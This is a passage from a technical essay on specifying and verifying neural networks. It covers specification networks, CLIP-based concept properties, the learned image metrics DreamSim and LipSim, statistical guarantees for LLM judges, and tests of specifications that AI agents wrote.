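y1 ← f(x)  and  y2 ← g(x)
{ |x − y2| ≤ ε  ⇒  P(x, y1) }
```

To check a NESAL property, a verifier turns every unit of the networks f and g into constraints, as Reluplex does for a single network. It then adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition. In this example, they require that g returns "yes" and f does not return "decelerate". Any solution to the constraints contains a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

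This is an ordinary verification query about one larger network. The researchers used the verifier Marabou and mainly had to extend its input format so that a query could name several networks. The version 2.0 standard from Roy and colleagues now supports this, so using a specification network no longer requires a modified tool.

### Traffic signs and digits

The experiments used only tiny networks, on MNIST digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign. In the check of a sign's class, f had 36 hidden units, g had 15, and the images were 16 pixels wide. Including g raises the worst case from 2³⁶ combinations of unit states to 2⁵¹, and a detector good enough for real streets would add far more.

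Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 checks on a computer with 8 GB of memory, with a 30-minute limit on each. They show the running times only as a graph of accumulated averages, but just one benchmark reached the limit.

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g recognises class c, f answers c | counterexamples, one timeout | proved for every network |
| If g can rebuild the image, f is confident in its answer | counterexamples | counterexamples |
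| The outputs of f and g never differ by more than ε | counterexamples | counterexamples |

The paper describes the middle property as "classifies the input correctly with high confidence", but the formula does not refer to the correct label, so a network that is confidently wrong satisfies it. This property accounts for 2,000 of the 2,200 checks because the researchers tried 200 combinations of thresholds.

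The proofs for traffic signs are the most encouraging result and also the strangest, since they cover every possible input, including noise. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution made the property hold. It may also have held because g hardly ever returned "yes", in which case almost any f would pass. Knowing how often g recognised its sign would help to tell these explanations apart, but Xie and colleagues don't report it.

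The autoencoder made counterexamples more useful. Without it, counterexamples to the confidence property were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The published examples found with it look much more like handwriting. But an autoencoder may rebuild some unrealistic images well, such as a blank one, so it only approximates the precondition.

### What the proof is worth

Suppose that a verifier has proved the stop-sign property, and that people have measured how often g misses a sign. A bound on f's failures follows:

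```
proved:      for all x,  g(x) = yes  ⇒  f(x) = decelerate
measured:    Pr[ O(x) = stop sign  and  g(x) = no ]  ≤  δ
concluded:   Pr[ O(x) = stop sign  and  f(x) ≠ decelerate ]  ≤  δ
```

If f fails to brake for an image of a real sign, g must have returned "no" for that image, because the proved property guarantees that f brakes whenever g returns "yes". Every failure of f is therefore also a miss by g, so f can't fail more often than g misses.

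For example, if 2% of camera images contain a stop sign and g misses 5% of those, δ is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The car fails to brake for a stop sign in at most one image in 1,000, or at most 5% of the images that contain one.

Unlike misses, which make the specification too weak, false alarms by g make it too strong and don't affect this bound. For example, a g that always returns "yes" has a δ of zero, but the specification then requires the car to brake all the time.

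Anyone with enough labelled images to measure δ could also run f on them and count its failures directly. That count can't exceed the number of g's misses, so it gives a bound at least as good. The advantage of using g is that δ doesn't depend on f. A regulator could measure δ once and apply it to every driving network that passes the check, even if the developers had tuned their networks on the same labelled images, which would make a direct test on those images unreliable.

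The bound holds only for images drawn like the ones used to measure δ. If those were daytime photographs, and g misses 30% of signs at dusk, the proof still holds at dusk but only guarantees that f brakes for 70% of the signs. The bound also gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the images. An attacker who finds a sticker that hides signs from g can put it on every sign, and the property then permits f to drive past all of them. Such images may have been too rare in the original sample to affect δ.

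### When f and g miss the same signs

Suppose f, the network being verified, misses 100 of 10,000 signs. If g, the network serving as the definition, also misses 1%, independently of f, it recognises about 99 of those 100, and a verifier could find each of these 99 as a counterexample. But suppose both networks were trained on photographs without snow, and all 100 missed signs are covered in snow. If g misses them too, none of them is a counterexample. A faulty f is therefore more likely to pass when g has the same faults.

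The bound still holds in this case, but only if the images used to measure δ include snow. Images from the same collection as the training images contain no snow, so a δ measured on them is too low for winter roads.

Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on a different dataset from f, preferably with a different design and different settings. This helps, though two datasets can have the same gap if nobody takes many photographs in snowstorms. They also suggest that regulators could supply g as a reference, or that testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could do so as part of certification. A regulator could collect its own images, look for the rare cases that manufacturers neglect, and publish one δ for everybody. But then the whole industry would depend on the same g. If g took certain lamp posts for stop signs, every manufacturer would have to brake for those lamp posts or fail the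 check, and nobody's check would reveal the signs that g misses. (Manufacturers could also train f to agree with g, which creates further problems.)

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, take the opposite approach and read the concepts from f itself. Their example is "red and octagonal implies stop sign". A network that recognises stop signs probably represents redness and octagons somewhere in its middle layers, and a simple linear model, fitted to a few labelled images, can extract them. This needs much less training than a separate specification network. It can also expose faults that ordinary tests miss, such as an altered image that f still labels a stop sign although the linear model no longer detects an octagon. The paper proposes the method but reports no experiments. Its counterexamples would show that f is inconsistent, but the concept readings depend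 on what f has learned, so they may well fail on the same snowy signs as f.

### Other places for a trained model

Some later researchers put a generator into the specification instead of a recogniser. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses networks that produce images of a real-world change, such as different weather, as a few input numbers vary. The property is that f gives the right answer for every image the generator produces while those numbers stay within a given range. Earlier methods required both f and the generator to be piecewise linear. Most image generators are not, so the work includes a way to handle the curved functions in their last layer. A proof of this property covers only the generator's version of bad weather, so people still have to judge whether it looks like real bad weather.

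Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, 2025) verify systems in which a network turns an image into symbols and a logical program reasons about them. Exact verification is intractable in general, so they compute approximate bounds. They used this method to check a safety property on real driving data.

A medical project leaves perception out of the proof. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), a model generates findings and diagnoses from a scan. Software translates the findings into logic, and a solver checks whether the diagnoses follow from them under rules reviewed by clinicians. This can expose a diagnosis that the findings don't support. But if the model reports fluid that isn't there, a diagnosis based on the fluid can still pass.

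A trained model can also replace a written property in testing. In *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024) search a driving simulator for correct and incorrect behaviour near the boundary between the two, then train a classifier to tell them apart. They call the classifier a "machine-learned correctness property". It can monitor a vehicle during operation, and developers can produce one without learning a formal language, but its classifications come without a proof.

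### "Has ears" as a comparison of similarities

Training a new g for every concept takes substantial resources, but a vision-language model such as CLIP already covers many concepts because its developers trained it on captioned images. CLIP turns images and texts into embeddings, and its training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical.

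Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use this to define concepts. For "ears", they embed several dozen captions, such as "a photo containing the ears", and take the average. An image then "has ears" if its embedding is more similar to this average than to the average for any other concept on a list:

```
hasCon(x, ears)  =  for every other concept k on the list,
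                    sim(x, ears) > sim(x, k)
```

Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.24 to "ears", 0.20 to "wheels" and 0.19 to "metallic". By this definition, the dog has ears. If someone adds "hairy" to the list, with a similarity of 0.26, the dog no longer meets the definition of having ears. Mangal and colleagues usually avoid this by listing only concepts irrelevant to the image, but then someone must already know roughly what the image shows.

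Their experiments mostly use single comparisons, for example:

```
f(x) = truck  ⇒  sim(x, wheels) > sim(x, ears)
```

The property requires the classifier to answer "truck" only when the image looks more like wheels than like ears. In a test of such comparisons on a collection of photographs with 10 classes and 18 labelled attributes, nearly all of the expected comparisons for trucks held on most test images, except those involving the attribute "text". This is decent evidence that CLIP's similarities match people's use of these words. Dankworth and Schwalbe object that CLIP can confuse terms for things that look similar, such as "circle" and "octagon", and a stop-sign property would depend on that difference.

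### What was proved of a ResNet18

Mangal and colleagues studied ResNet18, an image classifier that labelled 96.73% of the test photographs correctly. Verifying it together with CLIP's image network would be very hard, so they verified only its last step, a single linear layer that takes an embedding of 512 numbers. To compare these embeddings with CLIP's text embeddings, they fitted a linear map from the classifier's embedding space to CLIP's. The map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of the test images.

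The remaining checks are linear, and a solver took at most a few seconds per property. Choosing which embeddings to cover was harder. The researchers drew a box around the embeddings of all images the network labelled "truck", and a smaller one around those it labelled correctly. They also drew 11 much tighter boxes around groups of truck images that activated the network in similar ways, and 10 such boxes for cars.

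They measured how badly each property could fail within a box, rather than only whether it passed. The tighter boxes did better, and different boxes satisfied different properties. But all the properties held together in only three boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, and each of these contained a single embedding, so the proof for it covers no more than a test on one image would.

Mangal and colleagues also checked CLIP as a classifier and found a counterexample to every property, even in the smallest boxes, which extended a quarter of a standard deviation either side of the average in each of the 512 directions. If the values in one direction follow a bell curve, only about 20% of images fall within those limits in that direction, so a box that requires this in all 512 probably contains few real images, if any. The counterexamples may therefore be embeddings that no photograph produces,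 which is the same embedding gap that arises with sentences. They conclude that their properties "hold only in small regions", much like local robustness.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reuses the caption averages and the linear map to explain classifiers' decisions. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, continue with proofs but replace the box with a path. They take a picture of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, and two captions, "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The two caption embeddings define a plane. The method rotates the part of the picture's embedding that lies in this plane towards "triangular" and leaves the rest alone. If φ is the angle, the difference between any two classes' scores along the path is:

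```
A cos φ + B sin φ + C
```

The constants A, B and C come from the embeddings. Solving for zero gives the exact points where the answer can change, without any search. For the gyoza, the label changes to "samosa" 77% of the way along the path.

The certificate is exact for the path, but the path has to match what people mean by "more triangular". Yang and colleagues compared the path with sequences of images that gradually change in the intended way. The share with an unchanged label differed between the two by an average of at most 9.6 percentage points for generated images, but 26.8 for photographs of aircraft from changing viewpoints. The vision-language model itself had put the real photographs in order, so even this comparison depends on the model. Yang and colleagues also calculate how the certificate shrinks if image and text embeddings are misaligned by a given amount, but the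 user has to supply that amount.

### DreamSim and LipSim

A trained network can also replace the pixel norm in a local robustness triple. DreamSim, a distance released in 2023, combines the embeddings of three vision models, including CLIP, and takes 1 minus the cosine similarity. Its developers tuned it on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people choose which of two variations looks more like a reference image. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamSim makes the same choice as people 96.16% of the time.

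DreamSim is also easy to fool. Ghazanfari and colleagues reduced the agreement to less than 1% by changing the reference image imperceptibly. In another test, small changes moved images an average of about 0.6 from their originals, which is normally the distance between pictures of quite different things. A triple that covers "every image within 0.3 of c by DreamSim" would therefore leave out many images that look identical to c.

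Their alternative, LipSim, uses an embedding network e that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if two images differ by t in ordinary straight-line distance, their embeddings differ by at most t. They trained e to imitate DreamSim and then tuned it on the same human choices. Every embedding has length 1, so for a reference x and variations a and b, the gap between the two distances is:

```
d(x, a) − d(x, b)  =  e(x) · (e(b) − e(a))
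```

If someone changes x by t, e(x) moves by at most t, and the gap changes by at most t × |e(b) − e(a)|. The choice between a and b is safe if t is less than the gap divided by |e(b) − e(a)|. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.22, and the embeddings of a and b are 0.4 apart, the safe radius is 0.08/0.4, or 0.2.

| | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 96.16% | 85.58% |
| Agreement after an attack of size 0.5 | 46.27% | 82.89% |
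| Agreement after an attack of size 2 | 0.93% | 72.20% |
| Agreement proved for all changes up to 36/255 | – | 62.88% |
| Agreement proved for all changes up to 108/255 | – | 11.18% |

LipSim loses more than ten percentage points of agreement with people in exchange for the proofs. Training it for a larger safety margin raised the last figure to 23.46% but lowered ordinary agreement to 82.89%. The proved radii are small. A change of 36/255 can move 1,296 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by one brightness step out of 255.

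The Lipschitz condition ensures that a tiny change to an image never produces a large distance, so the region "within 0.3 of c" contains every image whose pixels differ from c by up to 0.3. But images that look different can still be close together. For example, a network that gives every image the same embedding is also 1-Lipschitz, and it puts a goldfinch at distance zero from a pineapple.

Later work avoided much of LipSim's loss of agreement with people, but without proofs of robustness. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP to keep its embeddings stable under attack and then tuned it on NIGHTS. Their best versions agree with people about 95% of the time, and 82% to 87% of the time under attack. The robust training improved agreement even without attacks, perhaps because it makes the network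 rely on shapes more than on fine texture, as people do. The 82% to 87% range was measured using strong attacks, and a better attack could lower it.

The agreement also depends on the test. On a second dataset, in which people compare small distorted patches of images, the same models reach only about 75%, and 20% to 30% under attack. DreamSim itself reaches 73% without an attack. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) mentions early evidence that DreamSim penalises damage to prominent objects more than damage to the background. That may suit someone searching for similar photographs, but it may give too little weight to a pedestrian on a distant pavement. *CLPIPS* (2026) points out that distances of this kind approximate "average" perception, and proposes a version that adapts to an individual user.

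Choices between two variations also don't determine the radius. They show which image people consider closer to the reference, but not how far an image can be from the reference before people would call it something else. A specifier who wants to use DreamSim or LipSim in a precondition still needs an experiment like the one on damaged photographs to set the radius.

Researchers still use DreamSim to evaluate generated images. *What Comes Next?* (2026) compares 32 configurations of systems that draw the next page of a story, and finds that DreamSim's distance and CLIP's similarity rank them almost identically (correlation −0.98). This agreement supports either measure less than it seems to, because CLIP is one of the models inside DreamSim.

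## What does a statistical guarantee of human agreement promise?

DreamSim's 96% agreement with people is a measurement on a sample. No sample can establish that a postcondition holds on every covered input, but it can support the weaker claim that the postcondition holds on most of them:

```
{ x is a random input from the population of interest }
r ← f(x)
{ Q(x, r) holds with probability at least 95% }
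```

A sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so the claim also needs a confidence level, which limits how often such samples will mislead the tester.

### Fifty-nine trials

In the simplest case, someone tests a model on n random inputs and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 5%:

```
0.95⁵⁸ = 0.0510
0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485
```

A model that violates the postcondition on 5% of inputs or more therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 trials, and 59 is the smallest number of trials for which this is true. If a model passes them all, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its violation rate is below 5%.

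The required number of trials, 59, doesn't depend on the size of the network, whereas a verifier's work can double with each added unit. But nearly one input in 20 could still violate the postcondition. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995, or roughly 3 divided by the limit. At the 5% limit, a tester who wants to allow for one violation needs 93 trials instead of 59, and has to decide this before testing.

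The confidence level describes the test, not the model that passed it. Suppose a developer runs 59 fresh trials on each of 20 models, all of which violate the postcondition on exactly 5% of inputs. The chance that at least one passes is about 63%, so a developer who reports only a passing model's result has shown very little.

A person can easily give the 59 verdicts needed to approve a model once, but developers use LLM judges because nobody can judge a million answers a day.

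### An LLM judge as the postcondition

With J for the judge, the triple becomes:

```
{ x is a user's question }
r ← f(x)
{ J(x, r) = acceptable }
```

A program can evaluate this postcondition by running J. As with a specification network, the result shows what J accepts, which may differ from what people accept. LLM judges are also far too large for today's verifiers, so developers use them to test models or to screen individual outputs.

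Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested four judge models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. The judges disagreed with the human choice on 22% to 27% of the pairs. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But some of the errors are systematic. Judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, and Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model such differences statistically to correct them.

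Two other approaches use a calibration set to work out how far to trust the judge. One turns the judge's score into an interval, and the other lets the judge decline to answer.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction finds an interval that contains the human rating with a chosen probability, 1 − α. In its basic form, it has four steps:

1. Run the judge on n examples that people have already rated, and record the size of each error.
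2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up, and take the error at that position in the list. Call it q.
4. For a new output with score s, report the interval from s − q to s + q.

With 99 calibration examples and 90% coverage, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 and the judge scores a new output 3.7, the interval runs from 2.9 to 4.5.

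If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and in that case it is no larger than q. This proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new examples together would not change their probabilities. The intervals are valid however inaccurate the judge is, but those of a judge that scored at random would be too wide to be useful.

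The buyers of the similarity model set the allowance at half a point and asked whether every pair met it. With conformal prediction, they would instead choose the share of pairs, such as 90%, and calculate the allowance, q. If q were 0.8, they could expect the model's score to be within 0.8 points of the recorded rating on 90% of new pairs.

That 90% is an average over both possible calibration sets and new inputs. With 99 examples, the true share for one set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The 59 trials give a stronger kind of assurance because their confidence level limits the risk of being misled by an unlucky sample.

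### How wide the intervals are

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applied this procedure to eight summaries of each of 30 documents. People had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Because the researchers rounded these ratings to whole numbers, each interval amounts to a list of possible ratings. The table gives the average length of this list at 90% coverage, where a length of five is uninformative because the list includes every possible rating.

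| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |

Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge. This fits three of the columns, but for coherence the choice of judge changes the average from 3.04 to 4.51.

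The ranking of the criteria also depends on the method. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the same collection of summaries but fitted the intervals to the probabilities that the judge gave each of the five ratings. With the method they thought struck the best balance, the intervals averaged 0.6 to 0.7 points for consistency, about 0.9 for fluency, 2.0 for relevance and 2.3 to 2.6 for coherence, on a scale that spans 4 points. Fluency and consistency, which had the longest lists in the table, have the narrowest intervals here.

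Bias in the judges probably explains most of this. GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores were off by almost 2 points on average. An interval centred on the raw score has to be wide enough to cover that error, whereas a fitted interval can correct for it. When Sheng and colleagues used the middle of the fitted interval as the score, the average error fell to about 0.5.

A narrow interval doesn't show that the judge is good at the task. Nearly all the summaries are fluent, so a narrow interval near the top of the scale would cover most of the human ratings even without a judge. The interval midpoints had a rank correlation with human ratings of only 0.33 to 0.39 for fluency, compared with 0.51 to 0.66 for coherence.

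On reasoning tasks with only about 200 examples each, the same fitted intervals contained the human rating 84% to 88% of the time instead of 90%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the calibration sets were too small, but the theorem holds on average for sets of any size. A shortfall averaged over 30 random splits therefore suggests that some step of the fitting broke the theorem's conditions. Extending the intervals to the nearest possible rating removed much of the shortfall.

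Gupta and Kumar recommend asking a person whenever the list contains all five ratings. I doubt that this picks out the difficult summaries, because q is the same for every summary that a judge scores on a given criterion. For those summaries, the length of the list depends only on how close the score is to an end of the scale. If q is 2, a score of 5 gives a list of three ratings and a score of 3 gives all five, however easy the summary is to rate.

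Their other test gives a better warning about individual documents and needs no labels. They had each judge compare the eight summaries in pairs and looked for cycles, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If people's preferences form a ranking, at least one of those three verdicts is wrong. For coherence, at most 4.1% of all triples formed cycles, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For one document, 30.4% of the triples formed cycles.

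*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) also combines several judges' intervals into one by averaging their endpoints, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. Averaging loses the coverage guarantee, so the method needs a second calibration set to adjust the result.

### Letting the judge decline

In selective judging, the judge compares two answers and reports a verdict, J(x), with a confidence, c(x). The verdict counts only if the confidence reaches a threshold λ. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge or a person, or stays undecided. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose λ to guarantee that:

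```
Pr[ J(x) = human choice  |  c(x) ≥ λ ]  ≥  1 − α
```

They give this guarantee with confidence 1 − δ, using the same arithmetic as the 59 trials. They start with the highest threshold λ, count the disagreements among the calibration pairs above it, and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They lower λ in steps and stop before the limit exceeds α. With α and δ both at 5%, a threshold passes if 59 pairs lie above it and the judge agrees with people on all of them.

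The method measures a judge's confidence by prompting it five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaging the probabilities. A cheap judge goes first and passes the pairs it is unsure about to a stronger one. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' preferences, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of pairs. With a target of 85% agreement, a sequence of three judges ending with GPT-4 decided 63.2% of the pairs, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those decisions. The sequence met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, compared with the guaranteed 90%.

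Badshah and colleagues guarantee a chosen error rate only on average, as conformal intervals do. Their method shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages its probabilities, so a judge that always prefers the first answer ends up with low confidence. The confidence threshold is set using a total computed on the calibration set. For a 10% error limit, each correct decision adds 0.1, each error subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. Ten correct decisions with no errors are enough, while Jung and colleagues' rule would need 22 to guarantee the same limit with 90% confidence.

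The guarantee leaves many cases undecided. On MT-Bench, the four judges decided 25% to 54% of the pairs at a 10% error limit. At a 5% limit, the smallest judge decided about 2% and the largest 7%. Accepting every verdict with a stated confidence above 90% would have decided far more pairs, but 18% to 25% of those verdicts were wrong.

### When confidence misleads

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of measuring confidence on four datasets, with a target of 85% agreement with people. The table shows how many of 1,000 random splits met that target with one sequence of judges.

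| Source of confidence | AlpacaEval (instructions) | HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless answers) | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own, taken at face value | 0% | 0% | 36.1% | 31.8% |
| Jung and colleagues' simulated people | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| A small network trained for the purpose | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |

The last two rows use Jung and colleagues' procedure for setting thresholds, which comes with a guarantee of success in 90% of splits. On HH-RLHF, even the best method succeeded in far fewer splits, though it decided only 36.9% of the pairs.

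Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that greater confidence means less disagreement with people. The assumption is a weakness, since agreement falls as confidence rises in some of their data. But it may not fully explain the problem, because a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure remains valid when the assumption fails, and mainly loses coverage. Chance variation in the test sets, or the way several judges' thresholds combine, may also have contributed.

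Having more candidate answers makes the problem worse. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the best of several summaries. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 20, the share of splits in which one judge met its target fell from 82% to 50%. Their method uses conformal prediction to draw up a shortlist that contains the human favourite at least 90% of the time, then picks from it only when the judge is at least 90% reliable. The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the method met it in at least 91% of splits. But the combined guarantee also depends on the shortlist being no less reliable for the cases the judge decides than it is overall, and Li and colleagues support this with experiments rather than a proof.

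### The terms of the promise

All these methods promise agreement with recorded labels, on average, for inputs like those in the calibration set.

A recorded label is usually one person's choice or the majority's. Jung and colleagues collected three to five opinions on each of a sample of Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority on pairs that the judges decided, and 81.5% on pairs they left undecided. The judges therefore tended to decline the pairs that people disagreed on more, as they should. Even so, if a judge matches the majority on 90% of the pairs it decides, and its errors are no more common on divisive pairs, a randomly chosen person agrees with it only about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.902 + 0.1 × 0.098).

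The labels may also be biased, as learned distances can be. Sheng and colleagues warn that if teachers underrate essays in certain styles, a judge calibrated against their marks may do so too. Some cases have no label. Badshah and colleagues removed pairs that people had called a tie, so their guarantee doesn't cover ties, although many will come up when a judge is in use.

A judge can meet a limit on its average error rate and still be wrong about every case of a rare kind. Suppose 2% of the decided cases are medical questions, and the judge is wrong about all of them and about 8% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 9.84%, within a 10% limit. A separate guarantee for medical questions would need its own calibration set. If 2% of all questions are medical, collecting even 59 of them means going through about 3,000 questions.

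Finally, the new inputs must come from the same distribution as the calibration set. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) calls its guarantee "distribution-free", a common term in this field, which means only that the shared distribution can take any form. A change of topic, a reworded prompt or a model trained to please the judge can make the distributions differ. Some changes do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, they still met their targets in more than 90% of splits and decided only slightly fewer pairs.

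### Settling on one reading

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) raises a concern that would remain even if a model agreed perfectly with the labels. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a vague or ambiguous term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion by which people would normally decide. One example is OpenAI's instructions for a judge of political bias. The instructions use terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which different political traditions understand differently, so the judge must pick a meaning to produce a score.

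People and institutions settle the meaning of contested terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a court gives reasons and allows appeals, while a model applies its reading to huge numbers of cases and its users tend to treat the answer as final. They accept that models often have to choose a reading to be useful. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how much harm results.

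A calibration set can't reveal the problem if its compilers have already reduced each disagreement to a majority label. Agreement between judges doesn't help either, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it could make the problem worse by giving the impression that only one reading exists.

They suggest that developers reward models for expressing doubt, or have them show several readings side by side. A judge could also compare a new case with past decisions to see whether it is more like a post that moderators allowed or one they removed. Another proposal, already in use for content policies, is to run the judge on several paraphrases of the same policy and send the case to people if the verdicts differ.

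Paraphrases will catch verdicts that depend on the wording, but they may miss a reading that the judge applies every time. If the judge takes "harmful" to mean "physically harmful" in every version, its verdicts on an insult will all agree and no person will see the case. A stricter method, based on Fine's supervaluation, would be to write out the competing readings, run the judge once on each, and send the output to people unless all the verdicts agree. Someone would still have to list the readings and collect separate human labels to calibrate the judge on each one.

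## How can one tell that a specification misses what was meant?

A verifier can't check whether a formula matches what people meant. To find a mismatch, someone has to test the specification on examples of behaviour that people have already judged good or bad, and see which ones it accepts. This check is easiest to study on ordinary programs, because their intended behaviour is usually clear enough for researchers to count a specification's errors.

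### Four tests for a specification

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and asked them to write a precondition and a postcondition for each in the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The researchers then ran the conditions on inputs and outputs for which they knew the correct verdict.

Their simplest example is a program that returns the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from zero, or −1 if k is absent. Each row of the table shows a test and a faulty condition that fails it.

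| Test | Correct verdict | Faulty condition | Effect on the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | valid | each number exceeds the one before | too weak: lists with repeats aren't covered |
| input 3, 2, 3 | invalid | the list has the stated length | too strong: a correct program fails on unsorted lists |
| k = 24 in the first list, output −1 | right | the output is a position that holds k | too strong: "not found" is never allowed |
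| k = 20 in the first list, output 3 | wrong | the output is any position that holds k, or −1 if there is none | too weak: the first 20 is at position 1 |

The contest's official tests supply valid inputs and right outputs. The researchers took invalid inputs and wrong outputs from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants design to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. A hack that the site rejects as invalid serves as an invalid input, and when a hack breaks a program, the program's output serves as a realistic wrong answer.

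Of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications, 77% passed the tests with valid inputs and right outputs, but only 58% also passed the tests with these bad examples. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8% of the problems.

One of Codex's failures came from a problem about pairing up all the whole numbers in a range so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1:

```
meant:     the greatest common divisor of a and b is 1
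written:   a and b are not both even
```

The pair (3, 6) satisfies the written condition but not the intended one, because 3 divides both numbers. A verifier could therefore certify a program that returns this pair. Testing the specification only on correct answers would not have revealed the mistake, since every pair without a common factor also satisfies the written condition.

Codex could often solve a problem in ordinary Python even when its specification of the problem was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues could check its Python code for 187 of the wrongly specified problems, and the code was correct for 153 of them.

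Agarwal and colleagues also asked Codex to judge its own specifications. It accepted 49 of the 191 that had compiled but failed a concrete test, and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed. A different model might be a better judge, since Codex may have repeated the misreading that caused the original error. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the tests could also miss errors that no contestant thought to exploit. They estimate that detection levels off after about 25 to 50 tests of each kind, which suggests that more tests of the same kind would find few additional errors.

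### Searching beyond the tests

Given a correct program, a verifier can search for inputs on which a specification wrongly rejects it. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) did this for 164 Python problems. GPT-5's postconditions passed the existing tests 86.6% of the time, but only 13.0% survived a one-minute search by the verifier CrossHair.

Most of the failures came from missing preconditions. In one problem, a function must return the largest prime factor of n, and its description says that n is above 1 and not prime. The generated postcondition, which came from earlier work, required a prime that divides n. CrossHair tried n = 1, which has no prime factors, and reported a bug in a correct program. (The postcondition also left out "largest", so it was too weak as well.)

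When the researchers asked GPT-5 for preconditions too, 81.1% of its specifications survived, compared with 13.0% when they asked only for postconditions. This gap is due more to the missing preconditions than to the quality of the postconditions, because the two ways of prompting differed by only about ten percentage points once the researchers supplied the correct preconditions. Surviving a one-minute search is weaker evidence than a proof.

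Richter and Wehrheim used mutants to find specifications that are too weak. A mutant is a buggy version of a correct program, and the specification should reject it. GPT-5 had ten attempts at each of 164 problems. For 68 of them, it produced at least one specification that accepted the correct program and let the verifier catch every mutant.

In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) checked postconditions written by Claude 3.7 against hand-written tests that exercised every branch of the correct programs, which engineers normally consider thorough. They also used mutants to generate extra wrong outputs. The tests generated this way rejected 32 (9.6%) of the postconditions that the hand-written tests had accepted.

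Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models, all now well out of date, and none solved all 40 tasks. The task that every model failed was to find the string with the longest "stutter", a run of the same letter. Two models came close but also counted repeated digits, such as "11". Prasetya and colleagues remark that a human programmer might have made the same mistake.

A mathematical theorem has no outputs to test, but its specification can be compared with the original statement. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines three projects in which AI agents translated mathematics into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. An LLM judge compared each Lean statement with its English source to see whether each implied the other. By this test, 42%, 25% and 18% of the statements in the three projects failed to capture their source. In one case, the textbook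 stated a result for matrices of any size, but the agents proved it only for sizes 1 to 7.

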